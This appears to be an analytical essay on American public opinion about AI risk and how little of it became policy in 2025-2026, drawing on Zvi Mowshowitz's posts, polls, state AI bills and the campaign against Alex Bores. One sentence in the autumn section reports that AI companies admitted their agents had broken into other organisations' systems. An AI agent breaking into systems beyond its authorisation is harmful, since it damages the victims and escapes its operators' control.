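Fear of extinction, which Mowshowitz thinks people ought to have, is no longer rare in polls. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in early summer that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, although few ranked it among their top issues. In September, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, covered that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 39% thought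 AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The negative share was the highest since the poll first asked the question in March. Still, "mostly" is probably right, since the share of Americans who say they are more concerned than excited about AI is about twice the share who say extinction is likely.

### Water and data centres

Mowshowitz's favourite example of a false reason for disliking AI is its water use. Data centres use water for cooling, so many people believe that chatbots use enormous amounts of it. In *AI #138 Part 2* he relied on figures from Andy Masley, who runs a Washington group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Masley calculated that AI worldwide uses the equivalent of 0.008% of America's freshwater. The average American accounts for 422 gallons a day, enough for 800,000 chatbot prompts at about two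 millilitres each. Making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million prompts, and making a sheet of paper takes as much as 2,550.

Masley expected AI's water use to triple by 2030, which would still leave it tiny. A national average can hide a local shortage, but he also claimed that no data centre's water use had caused an acute shortage or raised prices anywhere.

The belief still spreads. *AI #156 Part 2* mentions a video with 72,000 likes about a couple whose groundwater had dried up near a data centre. Masley pointed out that the centre had not yet been switched on and did not draw on local groundwater. Construction debris had caused the problem. The couple had a real grievance against the builder, but it would have been the same if the building had been a warehouse.

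### Whether to join the campaigns

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, teased campaigners for a pause in AI development, saying he could run their movement far better and would recruit "everyone on Instagram who thinks chatgpt is evaporating the rainforest." In October 2025, Mowshowitz conceded that someone who cared only about stopping AI, and not about the truth or the collateral damage, would recruit them, and that such an alliance would have more impact. He still rejected it for two reasons.

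Mowshowitz expected bad results from a movement giving power to people who oppose AI because of its water use. They would demand rules about water, and the movement couldn't then steer them towards rules about superintelligence. He wants to convince people of true things with true arguments, so that they then act sensibly.

His other reason comes from decision theory. He thinks people worried about extinction had gained influence because they were so clearly unwilling to exploit false claims. If they would drop that principle whenever it seemed useful, others could have predicted this and would never have trusted them. They should therefore keep to it even when they calculate that breaking it would be better in a particular case.

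By February he was less comfortable. Sun had noted that the AI industry's best rebuttal on water came from Masley, who worries about AI risk. Mowshowitz complained that "ruthless liars" had meanwhile persuaded many lawmakers that talk of existential risk was a marketing stunt. He asked at what point the other side's bad faith leaves one "obligated to stop advocating for the locally correct answer". He also wrote that people whose enemies keep attacking them over political alliances start to think they might as well form those alliances. He added that he was "very much not there", but that "one has to wonder".

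The idea he was wondering about is milder than the one he had rejected in October, because it would not require invalid arguments. Masley could stop defending data centres without saying anything false, and campaigners could join forces with people whose complaints are accurate.

The spring 2026 Transformer article argues for a broad movement mostly on that honest basis. A March protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most, while millions worry about job losses, surveillance and harm to children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that the safety cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with those people. He also sees the concerns as connected, since unaccountable companies are behind both the everyday harms and the race to superintelligence.

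Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns will eventually drop extinction, and that its most popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, may be poor policy. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could ruin both. The article answers that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns, so there is little to lose.

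That answer is too quick, because a cause can rank last with the public and still have the attention of a few senators, and a discredited movement could lose that attention. Mowshowitz's argument gives no reason to refuse an alliance over jobs or child safety, as long as the campaigners believe what they say. Such an alliance would be difficult in practice, because a large coalition can't check what all its members post about water, and its leaders would often have to choose between correcting their allies and keeping them.

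### How much extinction risk people say they would accept

In the February post, Mowshowitz cited another poll in which the public agreed with him, this time to argue against Nick Bostrom's paper on risking extinction to save living people from old age. Bostrom counted only the lifespans of people alive today. He estimated that they might live about 1,400 years if all went well, assuming they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, someone with 40 years left should accept a nearly 97% risk of extinction, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. Bostrom said he did not endorse this way of valuing lives as correct all things considered, but Mowshowitz thought readers would inevitably take the paper as a recommendation.

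He contrasted this with the poll in which a majority would accept a risk of less than 1%. He did not say who the respondents were, how many there were or who polled them, so the result can't be taken to represent Americans in general. He called it a "revealed preference", but economists use that term for preferences people show through their actions, and these people had only answered a question. That may be why he doubted the figure himself. As evidence from behaviour, he noted that hardly anyone spends much of their wealth on anti-ageing research, though some people may doubt that the research would work.

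Even if people would really accept a risk of up to 10%, more than ten times what most respondents said, anyone who shared Mowshowitz's estimate of a 70% chance of doom would have to refuse the gamble.

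## Whether public support becomes policy, 2025 to 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but in 2025 and 2026 the federal government mostly resisted regulating it. Mowshowitz usually blames money, lobbying and bad faith. The polls suggest that it also happened because very few people base their votes on AI, as he had already conceded in the case of SB 1047.

### How much voters care

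In January 2026 Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how much campaign videos raise support for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people online. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but AI had risen more in a year than any other issue.

In The Argument's poll that summer, Jain reports, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought it likely to make humanity extinct. A quarter of all voters held that belief but left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Most of the 6% must have had other reasons for choosing it. Jain suspects that the danger will stay theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans once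 it happened.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) argues that bad ratings for AI don't show that a backlash is coming, because Americans have disliked social media for ten years and no meaningful political action has followed. The comparison is good, but 29th place is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Blue Rose's respondents put AI above guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Guns and abortion matter in elections partly because a determined minority votes on them, and an average ranking can hide such a minority. On The Argument's figures, though, only a tiny minority would vote on extinction.

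After the SB 1047 veto, Mowshowitz thought that rising salience might change Governor Newsom's mind, but he feared the wrong kind of rules. He still had that fear in late February 2026, when he answered a suggestion, which he says comes up every so often, that people worried about extinction should have campaigned on jobs and other everyday harms. Even if that worked, he wrote, people would "try to solve the wrong problem using the wrong methods", and extinction would have received even less attention.

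### The attempt to block state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from the bill.

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, gives a less flattering account of this apparent victory for public opinion. The ban's opponents ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who had warned about extinction on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's right-wing talk show. They didn't need a common view of AI, only a dislike of the ban or of Ted Cruz, the senator promoting it. Leicht writes that the coalition began to split once the question became what the law should say.

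Mowshowitz called the proposed ban "insane". In the same February post, he complained that supporters of regulation mostly had to defend against the ban and a $100 million political fund set up by the industry. Blocking the ban left existing state laws in place but did not produce new ones.

California and New York did pass laws that year. California's SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Mowshowitz agreed with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that both laws were marginally helpful but very watered down. Dean Ball, who had helped write the joint poll on SB 1047, pointed out that the laws let companies set their own standards and provide no way to confirm that the companies meet them. Mowshowitz added that a company caught breaking its promises might pay a few million dollars and would not take the penalty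 seriously.

These laws make the gap between opinion and policy less clear. SB 53 arguably provides what people ask for when they tell pollsters that AI companies should follow safety rules. Legislators can therefore satisfy a large majority with a law that changes little, and few voters will read it closely enough to object.

### White House pressure on Utah

In February 2026 the White House was pressing Utah to abandon HB 286, a bill that resembled SB 53. An official told the Financial Times that the resemblance was the reason. Critics of SB 53 say it burdens American companies with bureaucracy while they compete with China.

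In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz called this "exactly backwards". Opponents of state AI laws usually complain that companies will face fifty different sets of rules, but if Utah copied California, one set of procedures would satisfy both states. SB 53 was also so mild that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, considered it potentially acceptable as a national standard. Mowshowitz concluded that the overlap was great news for the White House if it was "not lying about what it cares about".

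HB 286 went further than SB 53 in some ways. It would have protected whistleblowers more broadly and required a child protection plan from any company with a million monthly users. Companies would also have had to file quarterly reports with Utah itself. Mowshowitz thought these reports were the strongest reason to object, since no company wants to file separate reports with fifty states, but he expected that legislators could fix such details, whereas the White House called the bill unfixable.

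He cites no poll on HB 286, and his explanation has little to do with public opinion. He suspects bad faith, but the administration may sincerely dislike both SB 53 and a copy of it, even if one of its advisers would accept SB 53 as part of a national deal. In that case, it mainly objects to the rules themselves, and the prospect of fifty different sets of rules is at most a secondary complaint. Republican legislators in Utah also had a practical reason to listen, because a president of their own party can hurt them more quickly than voters who rarely think about AI.

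### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. His main opponent in the advertising was Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, traces the group's money to OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2025 the group promised to keep Bores out of Congress as payback for his work on the RAISE Act, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

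The attack ads that Mowshowitz discussed in February were about immigration. They accused Bores of hypocrisy over ICE because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores denied the accusations and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Mowshowitz called the ads highly misleading and presumed they were outright lies. He thought Bores was really being targeted because he wanted to impose transparency and other duties on AI companies. He also pointed out that much of the money behind the ads came from people at Palantir, which Bores had left to avoid its ICE work.

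Leading the Future attacked Bores over something other than the RAISE Act, which suggests that it had also seen the polls and did not expect Democratic voters to share its view of AI regulation. The strategy still puzzled Mowshowitz, because the group had announced beforehand that business interests close to the Republicans would go after a candidate in a Democratic primary.

Bores's AI platform covered much more than the danger Mowshowitz worries about. It included child safety, deepfakes, electricity prices and retraining for workers, as well as independent safety tests for the most advanced models. Mowshowitz called it mostly "a solid list", but wanted more emphasis on advanced models and worried about its ideas on licensing and taxes.

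Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll with Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, despite $1.95 million of attack ads. The poll came from Public First Action, a group that supported Bores and was partly funded by Anthropic, and a one-point lead is too small to mean much. By the primary on 23 June, groups supporting Bores had spent $19 million and Leading the Future had spent $8 million, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher won with 39%. In his victory speech, he told both sets of AI companies that he would not take cues from either.

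Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the group gained little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so the result is very weak evidence of how many such voters there were. The side that wanted regulation also spent more than twice as much and lost, which doesn't fit a simple story of industry money beating public opinion.

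The group's larger aim was to frighten other politicians, and it seems to have failed at that. Piper argued the day before the vote that its methods had worked for the cryptocurrency industry but did not work for AI, and that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, told Politico that the group entered the race as a "genuinely frightening force" and left it without scaring many politicians. Calvin is not neutral, but in October Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that voters in several important states thought worse of campaign money from the AI industry than of money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

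Low salience and industry money probably work together. If hardly anyone will base their vote on a bill, a legislator who supports it gains little and may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The bill can therefore fail even if voters don't oppose it. The legislator's incentives change if the advertising itself becomes a liability, and the Bores race gave politicians some reason to think it could.

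### Autumn 2026

By the autumn, polls showed very strong public support for caution. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. In all five national polls that Hendrix compared, majorities wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. By then, several AI companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for a more moderate pace.

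President Trump rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China. He told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he conceded that the government could add some guardrails. In the AP-NORC poll that the Associated Press reported in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

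Yet Trump's position on AI hardly hurt his party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a September New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. It was the only good result for Republicans in the poll. In the AP-NORC survey, few people thought either party had an advantage. A voter who dislikes Trump's position on AI has little reason to change sides if the other party doesn't seem any better.

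A reader commenting on *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers* said they remembered Mowshowitz's newsletter covering a large poll with a "surprisingly balanced" result on regulation, but had lost the reference. Given the post's subject, "balanced" probably meant that liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. It could also have meant that supporters and opponents of regulation were evenly matched, which would be an exception among that year's polls.

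Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in the November midterms, at 1%. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

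The difference lies mostly in what was on the ballot. People voting for a senator weigh AI against prices, immigration and other issues, which nearly always matter more to them. A ballot measure covers one issue, so even a mild preference can decide someone's vote. These measures were also probably held where people already objected to a data centre, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how the whole country would vote.

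Blocking local data centres was the clearest case of public hostility turning into policy, but Mowshowitz had said in February that he did not think it was a good idea. He expected companies to build them elsewhere, shifting the strategic balance of power for the worse. He did not think the opponents were crazy, since data centres are one of the few places where the public can veto anything or extract concessions from the industry.

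His posts that autumn were nonetheless more hopeful. Two days after the midterms, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, mentioned them only as a possible reason for a quiet week, and gave more attention to Anthropic's warning that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own development. At Thanksgiving, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". He also thanked those who were "increasingly rallying to fight the good fight", a description that fits campaigners better than survey respondents. The same post has a section on senators calling for action on AI. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported that Amodei had listed five things AI legislation needs to include.

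### Whether higher salience would help

*Seductive Salience* argues that making voters care more about AI could easily make policy worse, even if it stopped politicians from ignoring the polls. Once AI becomes a leading political issue, Leicht expects people to blame it for all sorts of troubles, whether or not it caused them. Support for a bill would then depend more on inflation and the general mood than on what the bill does. Politicians would fit AI into the causes they already had. Leicht's example is an AI bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress, which he considers so incoherent that even likely supporters defend it only as a way to send a message.

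He thinks salience can sometimes help. Public anger works well for stopping things, as when it helped stop the ban on state laws, and large programmes such as redistribution after job losses can't pass without it. But he thinks some policies, including safety rules for advanced models, do damage if the details are wrong. Clumsy rules might push companies to use their best models only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. He wants experts and industry to settle such questions quietly before the public takes an interest.

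The blog post *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* takes the opposite side. It treats low salience as the main obstacle and proposes raising it by talking about job losses and other harms that ordinary people feel. It argues that hostile news coverage and trouble with local regulators would give companies a reason to avoid unsafe practices, even if Congress never passed a ban. This kind of pressure doesn't require a well-drafted law, so the proposal avoids part of Leicht's objection. But a hostile town council is likely to obstruct careful and careless companies alike.

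Mowshowitz shares Leicht's fear of bad rules, and his February answer about everyday harms applies to the blog post's plan. But he is less attached to precision. In the same post he relayed Brundage's advice to give up on ideal regulation and aim for most of the benefit with a fraction of the effort, because time was running out. Leicht acknowledges that people who think doom is very likely will accept any progress, even if it is unreliable. Mowshowitz puts the likelihood at 70%, so he has more reason than most to accept an imperfect law rather than wait a long time for a better one.

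Leicht admits he is somewhat uneasy about keeping the public out of the discussion, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve the problem first, and that voters can judge the results at the next presidential election. His plan also needs an industry willing to compromise. If companies appear to oppose every rule, he writes, supporters of regulation have a rational motive to stir up the public, and the industry will end up with harsher laws than it could have negotiated. Leading the Future had given them that motive. In February, Mowshowitz complained that his side's offers of compromise had been rebuffed, and he was already wondering how long it made sense to keep making them.
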